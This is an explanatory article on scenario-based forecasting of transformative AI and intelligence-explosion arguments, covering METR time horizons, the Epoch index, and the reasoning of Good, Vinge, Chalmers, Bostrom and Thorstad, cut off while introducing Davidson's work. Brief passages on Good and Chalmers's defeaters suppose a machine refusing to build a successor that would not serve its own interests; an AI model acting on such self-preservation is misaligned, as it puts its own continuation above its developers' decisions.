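# Scenario-based forecasting of transformative AI and the intelligence explosion

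## What an intelligence explosion is and what a scenario claims

Scenario-based forecasting of transformative AI means writing out, step by step, how artificial intelligence might change society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Scenarios range from a few sentences in one cell of a grid to month-by-month narratives like *AI 2027*, published in 2025. The boldest rest on the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. In such an explosion, AI good enough to do AI research would speed up that research, which would in turn produce better AI.

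### The terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and the researchers checked, traces the term to the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016. The definition covers any kind of AI that has such effects. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, gives examples that don't require general intelligence, such as narrow AI that ends energy scarcity, or a dictatorship that defeats its rivals with AI and then entrenches itself permanently.

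*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ in how much they require. Sarma and colleagues require systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Google DeepMind's "competent" grade of AGI requires AI that outperforms half of skilled adults, while some forecasters require AI that equals the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The choice of definition greatly affects the forecast date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Yet machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. Part of the gap reflects the time businesses need to adopt a technology, and part probably comes from the wording of the question.

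*Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Takeoff* is the period between some stated level of AI, such as the full automation of coding, and superintelligence. A takeoff is fast or slow depending on its length. An *intelligence explosion* is a sharp acceleration of AI progress, in which AI improving AI compresses years of progress into months or less. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that some economic models predict an acceleration of about this size once AI agents automate AI research. The *technological singularity* is a looser term for the point beyond which, on some accounts, machine intelligence makes human affairs impossible to predict with present models.

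*Recursive self-improvement* is another term that causes confusion, because people use it in both a weak and a strong sense. It is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a weak definition that includes any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. Sarma and colleagues at RAND reserve the term for systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. The process is already under way by OpenAI's definition but has not begun by RAND's, so what the phrase means in a headline depends on which definition the writer had in mind.

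Sarma and colleagues distinguish three points at which an AI advance could be said to have happened, which are when the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when ordinary products use it, and when it has a measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

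### Speed-up, feedback and superintelligence

Discussions of an intelligence explosion usually combine three claims that need separate evidence: that AI progress will speed up, that the speed-up will cause further speed-up, and that the process will end in superintelligence.

Progress can speed up without AI doing research, for example because companies buy more chips. That kind of acceleration would last as long as the money for chips did. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

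AI progress can speed itself up only if AI helps produce better AI, but a toy calculation shows that this is not enough for an explosion. Suppose that researchers need twelve months to develop a new generation of AI, and that each generation doubles the pace of work on the next. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the following one arrives after six months and the one after that in three. The sum 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24 months, so in theory endlessly many generations fit into two years. But if the easy improvements are made first and each generation takes twice as much work as the last, every generation still needs twelve months, and progress does not accelerate even though AI is improving AI. If the work triples each time, the intervals lengthen to 18 months and then 27, and progress slows down despite the feedback. Much of the serious argument about intelligence explosions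 concerns which of these cases resembles real AI research.

Superintelligence is a further step, because a feedback loop might speed up research for a while and then stall. Chips or data could run short, or AI could improve quickly at some parts of research and hardly at all at others. OpenAI's figures on its own staff's work show this unevenness. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, but the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. Choosing what to study may be harder still. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. If that weakness lasts, human judgement will limit the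 pace of research however fast AI writes code. It may not last, since the agents' overall success rate doubled in seven months, which makes current failures weak evidence of what AI will be unable to do.

### Scenario, forecast and model

A scenario describes a course of events that follows from stated assumptions, with or without a probability attached. A probability forecast gives the probability of a defined event by a certain date, and the forecaster doesn't have to explain how the event would come about. In early 2026, for example, users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, put the median date for AGI at about 2033, which did not commit them to any account of how it would arrive. A quantitative model turns inputs into outputs by explicit rules. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* of 2020, as Sarma and colleagues summarise it, projects when computing power will match an anchor such as the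 capacity of the human brain, and Cotra used this projection to derive a median date of around 2050.

These forms are often combined. A scenario can take its dates from a model, and its author can assign probabilities to its branches. Readers still need to distinguish them, because adding detail makes a story more convincing but makes it less likely that all of it will come true. If each of ten steps is 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%.

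Whether a scenario has failed depends on its purpose. Some scenarios *explore* what could happen. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI scenarios the same way, choosing ones that are plausible, consequential and demanding. Such an exercise fails if a scenario contradicts itself or if the set of scenarios as a whole doesn't cover what actually happens, but not simply because the event it prepared for never occurs.

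Other scenarios *predict* what will happen. These predictions fail if the events don't happen, happen at the wrong time, or have quite different causes. They must also be specific enough to be wrong, which "companies will rely more on AI" hardly is. If a forecaster gave a scenario a probability of 20%, a single case isn't enough to judge the forecaster, since such scenarios should fail to occur four times in five. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check whether its probabilities are well calibrated.

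Scenarios may also *recommend* a path by showing how a good outcome could come about and whose decisions would produce it. Such a scenario fails if the people in it could not or would not act as described, if their actions would not lead to the outcome described, or if that outcome would in fact be bad. A probability alone is little use for recommending a path, because someone who learns that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether a given policy would raise or lower it. Sarma and colleagues therefore ask for conditional forecasts, with the policy and without it.

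Authors do shift between these uses, usually by recasting a failed prediction as an exploration. Warnings are also hard to assess, because readers who take one seriously may prevent the events it describes. The nine cases that follow were chosen because each shows a different way of reasoning about transformative AI, with the reasoning explicit enough for critics to challenge.

### Why forecasters turn to scenarios

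Forecasters normally begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. The definition of transformative AI supplies two precedents, the agricultural revolution some ten thousand years ago and the industrial revolution, and neither involved a technology that could work on its own successor. Experts also have no track record of success in forecasting AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of a small set of past predictions, in which forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the prediction.

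Experts also disagree widely. The survey median is 2047, but in November 2026 the commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of AI fully automating AI research during 2027 at somewhat under a half. He was disagreeing with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, whose forecast was bolder still. The milestones differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They also note that in one forecasting tournament, specialists and skilled generalist forecasters remained far apart on the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. Averaging such opinions hides the reasons for them, while a written-out scenario at least lets two people find the step at which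 they disagree.

The causes also act on one another. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips to train still better AI. The theft of a leading model could lead a government to take control of its country's data centres, and a bad accident could turn the public against the industry and lead to rules that slow research. A narrative can include events like these, which a trend line leaves out. But the writer decides whether the theft or the accident happens, and in which year, so scenarios are better suited to showing how an outcome could come about than to showing that it will.

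### The time horizon

Anyone who puts dates into a scenario needs a measure of progress to extrapolate. The most popular is METR's *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced to express AI abilities in human terms. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

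METR first estimates how long human experts take over each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success, which falls as tasks get longer. In symbols, with *t* for the human time, *h* for the 50% horizon and *β* for the steepness of the fall:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon; with *β* = 1, it is a quarter as long. All times measure how long a task takes a human, not how long the machine runs.

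METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She advises against taking the estimate literally because the task suite had few very long tasks, and METR had guessed the human time for many of them. Anthropic has released stronger models since, but METR notes on the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite used. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

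Estimates of how fast AI time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum author, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises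 between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

For scenario writers, the most damaging limit of the horizon measure is that test tasks are tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that extrapolations of the horizon greatly overstate what AI does on real research. OpenAI's figures support him at least on the level of the horizon. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on that work, well short of 12 hours. The two sets of tasks differ in more than tidiness, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a company can hand any 12-hour job to AI.

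### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score per model. It therefore covers a broad range of tests and remains useful after models max out any one benchmark. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above the trend for reasoning models that came before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

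A score of 174 does not correspond to any quantity outside the index, so a ten-point rise does not translate into hours of work or speed of research. A single score also hides how a model's abilities vary between skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering, the skill that matters most directly for automating AI research, it gives Astra 164 and Fable 167. Gaps of two or three points also need a margin of error, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) changed the statistical method partly to provide a better-justified one. No statistical method can fix the underlying benchmarks, which, as Sarma and colleagues point out, often saturate within two years of release and sometimes leak into training data.

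## Good's ultraintelligent machine and the philosophical argument

I. J. Good made his argument for an intelligence explosion when the best computer programs played draughts and proved elementary theorems. He had no trend in AI to extrapolate, so he defined a very clever machine and reasoned about what it could do. Philosophers have since restated his few sentences as numbered premises, which makes it clear that the argument rests mostly on one claim about how much better each machine would be than its predecessor at designing the next.

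### Good and Vinge

Good (1962) gave an early version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He supposed that engineers had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for slightly more money, that of the baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than ever before.

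The famous version came in an essay that most authors date to 1965 and some to 1966. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. The argument then has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
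3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at designing machines than any person.
4. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Few people would deny that designing machines takes intellect, so the machine's superiority as a designer follows from the definition. It is harder to show that the machine could design one better than itself. Good presumably reasoned that people had designed the first such machine, so a better designer than people should be able to improve on it. But he compared the machine with individual people, and building such a machine takes thousands of people working over decades and drawing on the work of thousands before them. A machine could be a far better designer than each of them and still be worse than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine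 might make up the difference, but that is a further assumption. Even if the machine does design a better successor, the definition does not guarantee that the successor will manage an equally large improvement.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before the end of the twentieth century, and in 1962 he had guessed 1978. Both forecasts were wrong. These errors don't undermine the logic of his argument, which contains no dates, but reasoning of this kind evidently gives little help with timing. Good was more accurate about the design. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he expected the machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry",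 as today's leading AI systems do, at least in simulated form.

Good also anticipated two of the main objections. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and a selfish machine might not build a better one to replace it. He suggested addressing the second problem by letting the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name and new dates. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Three of the four depend on better hardware. Vinge concluded from the hardware trend that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030,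 a window still open at the end of 2026.

Vinge's more important addition was the claim that superintelligence limits what anyone can predict. Once minds better than ours drive progress, he argued, they will create still better minds on ever shorter time scales, and people will have to discard their old models of the world. He reported that science fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. If he was right, scenario writers can describe the approach to superintelligence but have no sound method for describing what comes after it.

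Vinge also named the signs to expect if he was wrong, which few such forecasters do. In that case, people would be unable to automate the design work behind better hardware, and performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Transistor counts kept rising well after that. This removes one reason to doubt him but only weakly supports his forecast, since human engineers with good design software could have kept the curve going without any machine "waking up".

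### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used *AI* for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, *AI+* for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and *AI++* for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

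1. Barring defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

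Chalmers gave two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the evolutionary argument. Intelligence may evolve on hardly any planets, but beings who ask about it will always find themselves on a planet where it did, so our existence is poor evidence that the process is easy. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain emulation to support the premise that there will be AI.

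The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether people produce AI by an "extendible" method, one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers observes that biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter. Machine learning, the method used to build the AI systems of 2026, looks extendible because its users can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

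The last step, from AI+ to AI++, is Good's loop. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than its creator, and let *δ* be the ratio of its intelligence to its creator's. If each system can create another that is better by at least the same ratio, the *n*-th system has at least *δⁿ* times the intelligence of the original creator, and a long enough chain passes any level. This assumes what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The argument needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

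Chalmers shows that the argument works with any ability *G* that amplifies itself, meaning that systems better at *G* are proportionately better at making systems with *G*. The argument therefore doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence, which many psychologists doubt exists. Programming is a plausible candidate for *G*. For the result to matter, increases in *G* must also raise some other ability *H* that people care about, such as doing science, or at least the ability to build systems with *H*.

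### The proportionality thesis in numbers

Chalmers mentions the case that would sink the thesis, in which a 10% gain leads to a gain of 5%, then of 2.5%, and so on. Set the intelligence of the original designer at 100 and compare that series with one in which every generation improves on the last by 10%:

| Generation | Constant 10% gain | Each gain half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
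| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

The constant series passes a hundred times the starting level at the 49th generation and keeps growing. The halving series produces no explosion, even though every machine in it is better than its maker. Its gains add up to only 20% (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …), or about 21.4% with compounding, so it never reaches 122, however many machines follow.

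A series that converges can still have a very high ceiling. If each gain is 99% of the one before (10%, 9.9%, 9.8% and so on), the series also levels off, but at roughly 17,000 times the starting level. It passes the hundredfold mark at the 65th generation, compared with the 49th if gains stay at 10%. Diminishing returns therefore refute the argument only if they diminish fast enough to stop the process below superintelligence.

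The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the argument is unsound because a series of shrinking increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule out such a series by requiring each system to beat its creator by at least a fixed margin. That is a fair defence of the logic, but it leaves open whether real AI systems would keep up the margin.

Chalmers gives only brief evidence for this. He expects a 10% gain in ability to bring breakthroughs worth more than 10% to the next generation. He also compares Alan Turing with an average person, suggesting that a small difference in design ability determined whether the result was a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two objections to this comparison. First, it covers only the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries still lay ahead, so it cannot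 show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. Second, it conflates intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have done what he did. Both objections are correct, and the comparison leaves the thesis about as uncertain as it was.

Whether growth in intelligence looks explosive also depends on the scale used to measure it. Repeated 10% gains compound into explosive growth on a linear scale, but they are equal steps on a logarithmic one. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence, but researchers have not yet agreed on such a measure.

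### The defeaters

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones. A nuclear war or an energy shortage would be situational. Motivational defeaters include a government ban on the research or a lack of interest among the machines themselves. An AI+ might refuse to build a successor because its designers built it to refuse, or because it could see that a successor would not serve its interests.

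This leaves the conclusion heavily qualified. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that the talk left its key terms undefined and that every premise held only if nothing got in the way. The printed paper defines the terms and limits what counts as a defeater, because the argument would be empty if anything that prevented an explosion counted. Diminishing returns, for example, are not a defeater, because premise 3 is false if they set in early enough.

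Still, a forecast depends on how likely the defeaters are, and Vinge and Chalmers disagreed about that. Vinge thought that governments could not stop the process even if they were in deadly fear of it, because automation offers such large advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else developed the technology first. Chalmers heard the same reasoning from cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, who agreed that their government would not block AI+ because it would fear that a foreign power would build it. He still thought motivational defeaters were the most likely way for the explosion to fail.

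### One project or many

A separate dispute concerns whether one project would pull far ahead of the others during an intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated this on a blog in late 2008, and the institute published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is the sound of something taking off very fast.) Yudkowsky held that an AI able to rewrite its own design could go from modest to overwhelming abilities so quickly that no other project could keep up. Hanson also expected growth to speed up, perhaps dramatically, but across a whole economy of firms that trade with and copy one another. He argued that farming and industry had each raised the growth rate enormously without any one village or factory taking over the world.

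One of Hanson and Yudkowsky's test cases was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Hanson pointed out that this self-improving team never pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the feedback loop was too weak to count, because better tools left the inventors' brains unchanged, whereas an AI could improve the intelligence that does the inventing.

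Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether progress in AI comes from a few deep insights, which one project could keep to itself, or from many small improvements, which spread to other projects. Lee's comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed that the leading companies are close together so far, as Hanson would have predicted. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once an AI can do most of the research on its own successor, so the two companies' scores do not yet test it.

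### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) offered a way to compare such cases. As Thorstad sets it out:

rate of intelligence change = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. An intelligence explosion requires high optimization power while recalcitrance stays low.

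The formula is close to a definition, so everything depends on how the two quantities change as the system gets smarter. Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Suppose that people alone, working at a constant rate, would then double the system's intelligence every 18 months. Now let the system add effort of its own, equal to the human effort at first and rising in step with its intelligence. With *I* for intelligence as a multiple of its starting level and *t* in months, the equation is

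d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*) × *I*, where *k* = ln 2 / 18

Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must break down before then. If recalcitrance stays constant instead, the final *I* drops out of the equation, and after 18 months the system's intelligence has tripled and is growing exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system is a little over twice as intelligent after 18 months and then improves by roughly equal amounts each month. Whether the formula produces an explosion or steady growth therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes, even when the initial effort is the same.

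Bostrom's historical evidence for falling recalcitrance was Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity. If roughly constant effort doubled a system's capacity every 18 months, each doubling must have become easier relative to its size. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Doubling hardware capacity is also not the same as doubling intelligence. Bostrom also suggested that engineers might quickly speed up the first brain emulation, feed an AI far more knowledge, or find one missing insight in software. Any of these could happen, but none of them shows that gains would stay easy to achieve over many rounds of improvement.

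### Thorstad's five objections

In his own case against the explosion, Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that anyone has good reason to expect their intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. The abstract of the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) called such growth assumptions "scientifically implausible". The published version calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend. Chalmers had anticipated several of the objections, and evidence from after 2024 is relevant to another.

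Thorstad first argues that sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim, which deserves little credence until its advocates produce correspondingly strong evidence. Showing that it is physically possible is not enough. He cites a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A defender can answer that the objection fits Bostrom's model much better than Chalmers's argument. Thorstad says that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. But Chalmers requires only "decades", so twenty years would be fast enough, although this reply defends a slower and less dramatic claim than the one that made the idea famous.

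The objection with the most data behind it is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He adds that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

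Thorstad's hardware example also supports the other side. Chips kept improving exponentially through the eighteen-fold rise in difficulty because companies kept adding researchers and money. That rise is about 7% a year, a serious burden if researchers are humans who need decades of education. If each advance in AI also supplies more and better researchers, research input might grow faster than the difficulty. Whether it would depends on the *returns to research*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Neither Thorstad's examples nor Chalmers's remark about Turing is enough to determine this number.

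Bottlenecks could stop the loop even if ideas stayed plentiful, a point Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest could not be sped up, the whole would run only ten times as fast. AI research has parts that are hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building chip factories and generating power. The best reply is that a tenfold speed-up is already large. A laboratory that did a decade's work in a year would produce most of what people mean by an intelligence explosion, at least until it reached the next bottleneck. Engineers would also work on whatever was slowing them down, so the remaining tenth could shrink. But a hundredfold speed-up would require 99% of the work to become almost instantaneous, and none of the works discussed here shows that it could.

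Physical limits are a stronger objection. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat when designers pack them more densely, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that growth in AI will slow as growth in chips has. Chalmers accepts that limits exist but sees little reason to think that human brains are near them, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper bound. This seems right, and physical limits could be far enough above human intelligence to leave room for AI++. The more immediate risk is that money or electricity will run short first. Chalmers counts such shortages as situational defeaters, so they don't undermine his argument, but they do make its conclusion less likely to come true. Epoch AI's count of new capacity shows that they have not stopped the growth of computing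 so far.

The last objection is that exponential growth in hardware has not produced exponential growth in intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. If that pattern holds, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

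The choice of scale also weakens Thorstad's objection. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, which is logarithmic: a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited advocates to name another measure that rises exponentially, and in 2024 he could fairly say that nobody had. METR's time horizon, published in 2025, is a candidate, since the length of task that AI can complete has kept doubling, but it doesn't settle the matter. Fithian's reanalysis found that equal multiples of the horizon do not represent equal gains in ability, and a longer horizon on software tasks is not the same as a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI.

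### The premises that lack direct support

The early steps of Chalmers's argument have held up better than the last one. Human brains show that matter can be arranged to think at the human level, and machine learning has so far behaved like an extendible method. The assumption that one ability will raise the others has less support. By OpenAI's own figures, its agents are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves finished models, so even within one company's AI work, these abilities have not risen together.

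The proportionality thesis has no direct support over more than a step or two, because nobody has yet observed a chain of AI systems in which each designs the next without people doing much of the work. METR's 2026 investigation at Anthropic comes closer than any evidence available in 2010, but it examines AI working alongside human researchers. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the replies to his paper concentrated on this thesis, although he had named it as the most promising point to attack. The evidence against the thesis is also indirect. Drugs, crops and transistors all became harder to improve, but human researchers were doing the work, and better drugs did not increase the number of researchers.

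## The software feedback model

AI companies now use AI in their own research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two reactions to this. Some people see the early stages of Good's loop, while others see ordinary tools, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper. Both groups can agree that AI speeds up AI research, but they disagree about how strong the feedback is. Economists who study research model this feedback with an equation that turns Chalmers's proportionality thesis into a condition on two numbers, which researchers can at least try to estimate.

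### The growth equation

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the efficiency of AI software, *A*, as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If better algorithms let a company train an equally good model with half the computing power, *A* doubles. By one simple measure in the paper, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

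Let *R* stand for research effort, which for now means the number of equally good researchers. A standard equation for progress in any field of research is then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

The constant *c* only sets the units. The exponent *λ* describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. With *λ* = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but with a lower value they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly the easy improvements run out. With *β* = 0.5 and a team of constant size, *A* grows half as fast once it has quadrupled. If *β* is positive, a field can keep a steady pace only by adding researchers.

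Now suppose that AI does all the research. Whenever its software becomes twice as efficient, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. Putting *A* in the place of *R*, and letting *c* absorb the constant of proportionality, gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ* is larger than *β*, growth speeds up as the software improves. If the two are equal, *A* grows exponentially at a constant rate. If *λ* is smaller, progress slows even though AI is doing all the research and its workforce keeps growing. Researchers usually state the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β* is the return to research. In a field that grows at a steady rate, *r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time research input doubles, so researchers can estimate it from historical data.

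The equation also determines how the pace changes. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ* − *β*), so the next doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the last. Three examples show how much this matters:

| *λ* | *β* | *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | All doublings together, relative to the first | Rise in *A* before growth is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
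| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.76 | 4.1 | about 320-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 15 | ten-billion-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | no limit | never |

With *r* = 2, if the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take about four years in total. The equation must stop holding before then, as with Bostrom's formula. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, so the pace halves after ten doublings.

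At *r* = 1.2, progress accelerates, but software would have to become ten billion times more efficient before progress ran at ten times its original speed. Software might well hit physical limits first. An *r* above 1 therefore means that progress speeds up, but not necessarily that years of progress will fit into months.

### Davidson and the software-only explosion

Cunningham and colleagues trace this line of work to Aghion and two co-authors, who in 2017 derived conditions under which automation could accelerate economic growth. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, presented an early formal model of AI takeoff. In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth asked the narrower question of whether automated AI research could cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone. Davidson and Thomas Houlden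 then asked how fast and how large such an explosion would be.

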